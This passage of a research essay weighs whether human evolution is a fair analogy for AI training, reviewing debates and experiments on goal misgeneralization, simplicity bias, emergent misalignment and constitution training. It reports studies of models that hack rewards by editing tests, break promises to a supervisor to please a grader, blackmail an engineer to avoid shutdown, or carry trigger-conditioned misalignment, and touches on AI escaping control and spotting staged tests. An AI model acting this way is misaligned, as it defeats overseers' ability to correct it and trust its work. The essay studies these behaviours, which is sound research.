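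Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer make this suggestion more plausible. Pope listed three things an AI developer would have to do to repeat what happened in human evolution:

- build an inner learner whose own objective doesn't mention human values
- give it billions of times as much optimization as the outer process
- let it run without supervision

A reader asked whether very long chains of reasoning on hard problems come close to meeting these conditions.

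Training models that reason at length resembles natural selection more than ordinary text prediction does, but differences remain. A model that writes 100,000 words of reasoning between updates takes 100,000 steps, about 12,000 times fewer than Pope's figure for a human generation. It also starts each task with everything it learned in training, including its concepts of human values, while a newborn has to learn such things again. Unlike natural selection, which had no record of an animal's thoughts, developers can score a model's reasoning as well as its answer, though this may teach the model to write reasoning that looks good.

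Pope also doubts that developers would want the inner level to use far more computation than the outer one. He cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, which used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer loop. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner computation. This is evidence about what was efficient in 2023, and a system that kept learning for months after release would be a different case.

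### Whether a different mechanism makes evolution irrelevant

Pope concludes that we shouldn't use evolution as evidence about AI at all if we understand what made humans turn out as they did and that mechanism is absent from AI development. He imagines a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and argues that other car makers can learn nothing from its record. Mowshowitz replies that if such a company had dominated the market, that would be some evidence about whether to trust car makers.

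Mowshowitz also argues that if humans consciously pursued genetic fitness, we would find that reassuring about AI, so the fact that they don't must be a reason for concern. This follows from probability theory, but the strength of that reason depends on how likely the reassuring result was in the first place.

Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the claim that trained minds generally end up with goals other than their training objective, and that finding that humans pursue fitness would have cut this to 10%. If they had thought that finding 30% likely, then to be consistent they must raise their estimate to about 67% on learning that humans don't pursue fitness, since 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.67 ≈ 0.5. If they had thought the pursuit of fitness only 1% likely, their estimate rises to 50.4%.

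Pope says a world in which humans consciously pursued fitness would break nearly all his models of how optimizing processes work, so he is close to the second case. Mowshowitz finds such a world easy enough to imagine, so he is closer to the first. They can therefore agree about how evidence works and still disagree about how much evidence evolution provides.

### Information per generation and per update

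Another proposed difference is that selection gets very little information from each generation. In a 2003 textbook, the physicist David MacKay estimated the amount using a model in which a genome is a string of G binary digits, each either good or bad for its carrier, and the fitter half of the offspring survive. The population gains at most about one bit per generation if variation comes only from mutation, as in asexual species, but it can gain around √G bits if variation comes from sexual reproduction. For a genome of 100 million digits, that is 10,000 bits.

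Sex increases the gain because it makes siblings differ more. In a genome of 10,000 digits, half of them good, two unrelated parents differ at about 5,000 positions, and a child gets one parent's digit at random at each of these. The number of good digits per child has a standard deviation of about 35, and the better half of the children have about 28 more good digits than the average child. Two offspring of an asexual parent may differ by only a mutation or two, so choosing the better one gains very little. MacKay's figure for sexual species is probably too high, because he treats every position as inherited independently, while parents actually pass on long blocks of each chromosome together.

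A gradient descent update can't contain more information about what the developers want than the training examples and their scores do, because it is calculated from those and the current parameters. This limit holds even though each update to a model with a billion 16-bit parameters rewrites 16 billion bits, which makes gradient descent seem to convey far more information than natural selection does.

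Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a task and a program marks each one as a pass or a fail. The marks provide 1,000 bits of information if passes and fails are equally likely, and fewer otherwise. If 99% of the attempts pass, the marks provide about 80 bits, an average of 0.08 per attempt. That total is less than MacKay's estimate for one generation of a sexual species, though a training run can make thousands of updates in the time it takes a human to grow up.

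An example of a good answer provides more information. English has roughly one bit per letter when a reader can use context to guess what comes next, so a 500-word answer might contain 2,500 bits. Most of these bits concern facts and wording, and none of them distinguish kindness from approval if the two always coincide.

The same limit applies to selection. Even with 10,000 bits of information a generation, selection wouldn't favour animals that want fitness over animals that want food, sex and healthy young if both behaved the same way. The small amount of information in each generation can explain why selection was slow to build complicated machinery, but not why it would favour one goal over another when both led to the same number of descendants.

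Yudkowsky rejected the information argument before most of his critics made it. In item 15 of *AGI Ruin*, he predicts that people will rationalize ignoring the human case by saying that gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck. He objects that they give little weight to the only case in which an optimizing process produced a general intelligence, and great weight to cases in which none did.

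This is a reason not to ignore the human case, but it doesn't show that the bottleneck was unimportant. We have only one case, so we can't vary the amount of information and see whether the outcome changes. The two-parameter model supports Yudkowsky's conclusion better than his own reply does, because it misses its goal even without a bottleneck. It also suggests adding the right examples as a remedy, but natural selection had no way to look for them.

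### Breeders and developers

AI developers choose their training data and decide what to reward, so Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the method of training language models on human ratings, considers natural selection a relatively weak analogy and prefers animal breeding. He argued in 2022 that if people were breeding humans to be friendly and to accept correction, the humans they bred would probably stay that way across the range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully continued the breeding, he thinks it might break down only far beyond current human abilities.

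The best-known experiment of this kind used foxes. Dmitri Belyaev began it in Siberia in 1959 with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. His team tried to feed and stroke each pup by hand, recorded its reaction, and bred the tamest. In most generations they bred at most about 5% of the males and 20% of the females. Choosing one male in 20 provides up to 4.3 bits of information, and choosing one female in five up to 2.3 bits.

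Belyaev's colleague Lyudmila Trut reported the results in 1999. The team classed a pup as "elite" if it was eager for human contact, whimpered for attention, and sniffed and licked people like a dog. Elite pups made up 18% of the tenth generation and 35% of the twentieth. By the time of her report, after more than 30 generations, the share was 70–80%.

Trut also described changes nobody had selected for, such as white patches and floppy ears. In 2019, Kathryn Lord and her colleagues challenged this account. They traced the foxes' ancestry to Canadian fur farms, where people had bred foxes since the nineteenth century, and found photographs from the 1920s of tame foxes with white patches. The experiment therefore didn't start with wild animals, and some of the supposed side effects may predate it. These findings do much less to weaken the claim that selecting for friendliness produced friendlier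 foxes.

In 2026, a critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* used dogs to make a similar argument. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and many breeds rarely attack people unprompted. Genetic fitness would be the wrong standard for judging dogs, since people bred them to behave well in particular settings. The critic thinks gradient descent should work even better than breeding, because it doesn't depend on lucky mutations and can give a model concepts that would be very hard to encode in a genome.

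The same critic admits that a dog with superhuman intelligence might not be safe. It might prefer to replace us with owners who play with it more and love it more deeply, and to fill the world with happy dogs. People bred dogs to feel affection for something that humans provided, and a sufficiently capable dog could get it elsewhere. The critic also concedes that no analogy can replace studying trained networks, since training sometimes changes a model's behaviour in ways with no obvious parallel in animals.

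A member of MIRI's staff, speaking for himself, offered another objection to the breeding comparison. Tigers' bright orange fur is easy for humans to see against green leaves but hard for deer. Since selection depended on what deer could see, nothing kept the fur from being conspicuous to an animal with better colour vision. Developers may likewise select for whatever their tests measure and leave other properties free to vary. He added that breeders started with dogs, whose basic nature they already knew, and still produced pugs that struggle to breathe.

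A critic replied that properties the tests don't determine still don't vary freely, because neural networks tend to learn simple functions. In his view, the difficulty is choosing data for which the simplest fit is the one we want. This describes the problem better than the tiger example does, but it doesn't remove it. In the two-parameter model, kindness and approval are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity wouldn't favour either one.

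Developers' ability to choose data and rewards is probably the most important difference between selection and training, because it gives them a way to correct the other causes. Its value depends on whether they know what to correct. Breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop had full control over the criterion, but they ended up with hens that bullied other hens.

### What selection and training have in common

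Three causes of natural selection's failure to instill this goal don't depend on genomes: several goals can fit the same data, the optimizing process keeps the first one that works well enough, and conditions change afterwards. A commenter in *Natural selection vs gradient descent* makes a modest version of this point, saying that evolution is a fine example of some obvious facts about learning algorithms, though other examples would do just as well. One of these facts is that a system trained with a reward function won't necessarily have the explicit goal of maximizing it, or even know what it is.

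In the two-parameter model, training stops changing the parameters once w₁ + w₂ = 1, so they stay at 0.2 and 0.8 however long training continues. Similarly, once an animal eats, mates and feeds its young, there is little pressure for it to want fitness. In larger networks, other influences such as random noise or a penalty on large values can keep moving the parameters after the error is low. These might favour the intended goal or a different one, and researchers can test this with experiments on trained networks.

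The third cause, a change in conditions, is easier to address in AI training than in natural selection, because developers can test a model in many unusual situations and retrain it when it fails. The hardest change to test is an increase in the system's abilities. Technology gave people new ways to satisfy old drives, and a more capable AI would also have more options, perhaps including escape from human control. Developers can't safely test a model by giving it a real chance to escape, and a capable model may recognise that a staged chance is a test.

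Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, has focused on systems that keep learning without people supplying the data. According to Mowshowitz, Byrnes said that the language models of 2023 couldn't do this, unlike humans or AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In a January 2025 review of the debate, Byrnes agreed with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He replaced it with a story about a designer who gives humans their innate drives and then leaves them to learn and invent on their own. The designer chooses the drives deliberately, as AI developers do, but still can't foresee everything they will lead to once people have new knowledge and options.

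Pope's reply to Mowshowitz describes one way such learning could work. A model produces many outputs, a classifier picks the best, and the model trains on those, then repeats the process. In chess, the rules always determine who won, so the model can keep improving for a long time. In most other fields, Pope expects the classifier's scores to drift away from real quality until further rounds stop helping. Mowshowitz worries that the model would also inherit the classifier's flaws and that later rounds would amplify them. Training would then instill a proxy instead of the intended goal, as natural selection did, even though no genome is involved.

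Much of the disagreement came up again in September 2025, when the philosopher Will MacAskill reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MacAskill accepts evolution as an illustration that training doesn't guarantee the rewarded behaviour in new conditions, but thinks it is a bad guide to how difficult alignment is. He argues that developers will be trying to make models that behave as intended in unfamiliar environments, whereas evolution had no comparable aim. Developers can also observe a model in carefully chosen environments, shape its behaviour in detail, examine its internal workings to some extent, and train against a desire for power.

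One defender of the book answered that MacAskill had left out the part of its argument about hidden problems, especially those that appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. MacAskill's list of tools can be read as a reply to this part, but the defender thinks the strange behaviour of current models shows how poorly those tools work so far. Another participant thought it unfair to hold MacAskill to distinctions that the book doesn't draw carefully.

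Rob Bensinger of MIRI grants that engineers have many tools that evolution lacked, but thinks these won't be enough if companies race to build superintelligence. He also restated the argument without evolution, saying that training for success tends to produce a mixture of internal drives that happen to work together during training, that current models show signs of such a mixture, and that developers fix particular symptoms without understanding the causes. MacAskill replied that if present work is merely insufficient, it is hard to see how anyone can be so confident that more of it, with help from AI systems, will also fail. Human evolution can't settle that question, because natural selection involves no attempt to find and repair such faults.

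## Testing the claim on trained neural networks

Researchers can't rerun human evolution with a different objective, but they can retrain a neural network repeatedly. They know the training objective exactly, can change one part of the training at a time, and can test the result in conditions that were absent from training. They can therefore check whether networks fail to learn simple objectives and whether they learn complex ones.

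### Agents that ran past the coin

The first experiments of this kind used video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else, so the objective was very short to state. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end.

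When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and still ran skillfully to the end of the level. When the researchers made the wall behind the coin's usual place permeable, agents that reached it went through it all 114 times, so they weren't aiming for the wall either. The agents seem to have learned to go right.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. A later paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

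Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Doing this in 2% of levels, about 2,000 of 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. Shah and colleagues instead spread the coins over the last fifth of each level, and their agent could then find coins anywhere.

Agents mostly learned the objective with the extra levels and missed it without them. The objective was equally short in both cases, so its length can't explain the difference, which came from the feedback. But a little variation isn't always enough. In a maze game, agents that had learned to look for cheese in the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the researchers scattered the cheese over a fairly large area.

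Length may still help to explain which goal a network learns when several fit the data. Langosco and colleagues expect a network to learn a proxy instead of the objective if the proxy uses simpler features or brings reward more often, and they give the human concern with food and love as an example. In another of their games, agents earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless.

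Agents seem to keep their skills when they pursue the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents that did badly on the true goal scored well on a proxy goal that training never rewarded.

### Simplicity bias and its limits

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, defines simplicity bias as a network's built-in tendency to rely on simpler cues when several cues would each give perfect accuracy. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) tested this on pictures of simple shapes in which colour, scale, shape and orientation were equally predictive. The networks relied most on colour, followed by scale, shape and orientation, regardless of their architecture and starting parameters.

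This order closely matched the estimated Kolmogorov complexity of the cues. The researchers couldn't search every possible program, so they estimated how complex a network from one family had to be to label the training pictures by each cue. They also found that more parameter settings solved the task by relying on the preferred cues. Similarly, simple shapes were common in Dingle and colleagues' experiments because many genotypes produced them.

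In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), networks favoured a low-level cue over a more abstract one that took many more rounds of training to learn. When the researchers made the low-level cue unreliable, the networks began to use the abstract one as well.

Which cue counts as simple also depends on the network and on how its data is encoded. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, as if it preferred colour because colour is simpler than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the result and traced it to the colour channel the agent had learned to use to detect the object, which was an arbitrary choice. About one agent in 500 learned to solve the task in an unusual way. The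 encoding of the picture is part of the reference language, so changing it can change which goal is easiest.

*Neural Redshift* (2024) finds that some networks don't favour the simplest solution. The researchers varied the size of a network's starting parameters and the function that each unit applies to its input, then trained the networks on coloured digits, where colour was a simpler cue than shape. Networks whose random starting state produced simple outputs relied on colour. Networks with moderately complex starting outputs learned the digits best, and those with more complex outputs did worse. If this holds more widely, a complex target is hardest for a network with a built-in preference for something much simpler.

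Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, connect simplicity bias to a common assumption that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. They list three reasons why a model falls short:

- It may be too small to represent the best solution.
- Its training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet.
- The optimizing process stops before finding the best parameters.

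Since none of these errors is exactly zero, they conclude that the assumption always fails. This is true, but we can infer little about goals from it, because a classifier that mislabels one picture in a million falls short of its objective without pursuing something else. The failure in CoinRun is more serious and comes from the limited sample of situations.

### Narrow training with broad effects

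Language models can learn something much broader than their training examples require. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

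*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that others have reproduced the effect with different data, including bad medical advice. It also cites a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, which found that it is easier for the model to change its whole persona than to learn only the narrow behaviour.

This makes more sense if we measure a rule's length relative to the learner rather than in English, where "write insecure code" is about as short as "be malicious". A model that has read a vast amount of fiction and argument probably has a concept of a malicious character. By the invented figures used earlier, picking out that concept takes about 20 bits. A rule such as "be malicious in code and helpful elsewhere" combines at least four concepts and takes about 80. Both rules fit the training examples, which are all about code, and the model learns the shorter one. An easier solution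 isn't necessarily a shorter one, so the finding supports this explanation without proving it.

The explanation predicts that models will learn the longer rule if the data rule out the shorter one. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report a result that fits this prediction. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

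The model had learned a conditional rule, though not exactly the one in the data, since a fishing trip is not a recipe. The same happened when the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when instructed to format its answer as Python code. Without that cue, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would wrongly conclude that the benign examples had solved the problem.

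### Reward hacking and changed instructions

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by editing the tests meant to check a program. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that models which learned to do this in realistic coding tasks also became misaligned in other situations. The effect resembles the one from insecure code, but here the misconduct arises from reinforcement learning, without anyone having to write bad examples for the model to copy.

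Anthropic also used a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions tell the model that reward hacking is allowed. The model still hacks and earns the reward, but an obedient assistant would now do the same, whereas previously only a cheat would have. The length of the objective hasn't changed, but the data no longer favour the malicious concept so strongly.

Dubiński and colleagues found that the remedy is incomplete. They tested it by fine-tuning models on insecure code, obvious lies and imitations of Hitler, with instructions that made the behaviour acceptable. The models behaved well in ordinary tests, but the same instructions later triggered misalignment. Harmless instructions of a similar form also triggered it, even some with the opposite meaning. Training a model on its own outputs, or on examples that included reasoning, reduced the problem but didn't remove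 it. These were small fine-tuning experiments, so they don't show how often this misalignment occurs in commercial models.

### Whether training instills the pursuit of reward

A model whose goal was a high score for its own sake would be the closest AI counterpart to an animal whose goal was fitness. Developers don't want such a model, because the score is only a proxy for what they intend. It is also hard to recognise, because it will behave just like a model whose goal is to help whenever the process that assigns the score rewards helpful behaviour.

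*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model cares about its score. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research made two copies of a model and fine-tuned them on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no examples of behaviour to imitate. A model that cares about the score should change its behaviour to suit the grader.

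The documents had to mention both the grader and the users because, in early trials, a model that learned only what the grader preferred could infer that users wanted it too and adopt it for their sake.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using that tool.

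| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The models also leaned increasingly towards the grader on trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Their choices between users, company leadership and European law changed much less, so the later models weren't simply more responsive to what they had read.

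Training that rewards cheating strengthened the models' tendency to shift towards the grader's preferred style. The average shift was 33 percentage points in an OpenAI model and 86 in a version that another organization had trained to hack its tests. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

These results count against the claim that optimizing for a simple objective never instills it. The late version of o3 came to pursue, in part, something close to its training objective. Unlike our ancestors, who had no concept of fitness, the model could represent a grader. It also trained on many kinds of task, and meeting the grader's criteria earns reward in all of them, whereas a proxy suited to one task may fail in the next.

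Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader affect its behaviour, so the measurement doesn't show that reward is the model's final aim. A model might please graders only to avoid modification. The evidence of growth comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. Fine-tuning could also have changed the models in unintended ways. In a check on models with known loyalties, the method failed to detect a preference for users over graders on three of four tests.

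### Teaching long written principles

Some developers now try to instill a target that requires a long description. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) details the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its model Claude. Anthropic uses the document in training, but warns that Claude's outputs might not always match it.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured how well such training carries over to new situations. In one test, the model discovers that it faces shutdown and could prevent it by blackmailing an engineer. After the model was trained on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none aimed at the blackmail scenario, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

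They also compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good conduct. Training on about 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of examples that closely resembled the tests reduced misconduct from 22% to only 15%. When the model also explained its ethical reasons in the examples, misconduct fell to about 3%, or about 1% with 85 million tokens. Just 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well, although the model itself faced no temptation in them.

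This would be hard to explain if each additional detail of a complex target needed its own examples. The advice conversations seem to have directed the model towards a concept of good conduct that it mostly had already. But a company ran these tests on its own models, and low rates of misconduct in a few invented scenarios don't show that the model has learned the whole constitution. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on situations like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved more than later models in situations very different from those in its training. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards.

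Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed that a learner's earlier knowledge can determine which goal it learns from the same examples. They trained one copy of a model on documents that attributed a preference for certain cheeses to a belief in affordability, and another on documents that attributed it to a fondness for America. They then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. Afterward, the first copy preferred affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. In terms of description length, the documents had shortened the description each copy needed to get from the cheese preferences to one of the two values.

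Li and colleagues also compared three written specifications with the same five core rules, using the same amount of training data for each. One contained only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and a third added enough detailed rules to match the length of the second. Both longer versions led to better conduct in new situations than the rules alone. One model reinterpreted its rules to justify harm in 20% of cases after training on the short version, compared with 12% for the version with extra rules and 2% for the version with reasons.

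The extra text in the longer document may specify what the short rules left open without making the target more complex. The comparison is therefore evidence that fuller instructions help, but not that complex goals are easy to instill.

Rewards can also undo some of this training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a small OpenAI model a constitution with five rules, including one against helping people cause serious harm. They then rewarded both the original model and the constitution-trained models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 training steps, the original model's rate of harmful answers had risen from 8% to 82%, while the constitution-trained models had reached 60%. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same.

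A constitution without the rule against harm slowed the change about as much as one with it, so the rule didn't cause the slowing. The reasons given for the rules also made little difference. The researchers compared bare rules, rules justified by the constitution's authority and rules justified by American interests, and found overlapping rates of harmful answers. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' result, but reasons may help a model apply its rules in new situations without keeping it from learning to break them when it is rewarded for doing so.

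The constitution still had some effect. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models that had learned it argued that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. One argued that a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". In a separate experiment that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, Khursheed and colleagues found that models with a constitution also learned to cheat, but cheated less than the original model on simple written tasks unlike those in training.

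### An experiment on length alone

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a goal's description length on whether training instills it. The CoinRun experiment changed the feedback and kept the objective the same. The comparison of written specifications changed both the length of the document and the content of the training data. The test of colour, scale, shape and orientation comes closest, because the cues differed in complexity while the data favoured none of them. But the cues were ways of labelling pictures, not goals, and there were only four. The researchers also estimated complexity with networks like those they were testing, so the estimate may partly measure which cues such networks learn easily.

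A simple model suggests what a better experiment should measure. Suppose that a network initially favours each goal in proportion to 2^(−K), where K is the goal's description length for that network. Suppose also that each training example on which the intended goal and a proxy disagree provides e bits of evidence for the intended goal. After n such examples,

log₂(odds of the intended goal over the proxy) = K(proxy) − K(intended goal) + e × n

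If e is 1, the result depends on length and data as follows. Positive numbers mean that the intended goal wins.

| Extra length of the intended goal | No examples that disagree | 10 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | −5 | 5 | 95 |
| 20 bits | −20 | −10 | 80 |
| 80 bits | −80 | −70 | 20 |

In this model, length decides the outcome when informative examples are scarce but hardly matters when they are plentiful. Gradient descent may not select goals this way, so researchers would have to run experiments to fill in the table.

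Researchers could train a language model to choose between two objects. The goals would range from "choose the heavier one" to rules that combine five or ten concepts the model already has. For every goal, the same proxy, such as "choose the one listed first", would give the right answer in all but a fixed number of examples. They would then test the model on new pairs where the goal and the proxy disagree. They would need to measure each goal's length before training and confirm that the model could learn every goal equally well when the order of the objects was random. Otherwise, a failure might only mean that a long rule was too hard to apply.

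Longer rules could still differ from shorter ones in other ways, so a second version should keep the goal the same and change the learner. Before the main training, one copy of the model would train on documents that named and explained a ten-concept rule, much as Li and colleagues' models trained on documents about affordability. Another copy would train on equally long documents about an unrelated rule. Both would then train on identical examples that never used the name. If the first copy pursued the goal more often on new pairs, a shorter description in the learner's own terms would have made the goal easier to instill. If the two copies pursued it equally often over a wide range of n, including values where both often followed the proxy, description length would probably matter much less than Rogero or Pope supposes.
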